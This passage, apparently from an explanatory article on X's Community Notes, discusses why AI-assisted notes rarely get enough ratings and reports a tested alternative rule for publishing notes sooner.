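Collaborative Notes nevertheless reached the public less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone, and took longer to get a verdict. De and colleagues identify a lack of ratings as a major cause. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Collaborative Notes mostly concerned posts that had no other kind of note, and such posts may be harder to check or less interesting to raters.

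In the vaccine study, people were already writing notes about the difficult claims, but those notes lacked raters. AI makes notes faster and easier to write. If it adds notes faster than X gains raters, each note will receive fewer ratings on average, and more will fail to reach the threshold.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes already published by X. In a test on 857,256 past notes, this rule would have published 35,945 notes that X did not, and a sample of raters found them about as helpful as the notes that only X published. The rule would also have missed about a quarter of the notes that X did publish. Notes published under both methods would have appeared a median of 0.9 hours earlier under the proposed rule, a small gain compared with the typical delay of 18 hours.
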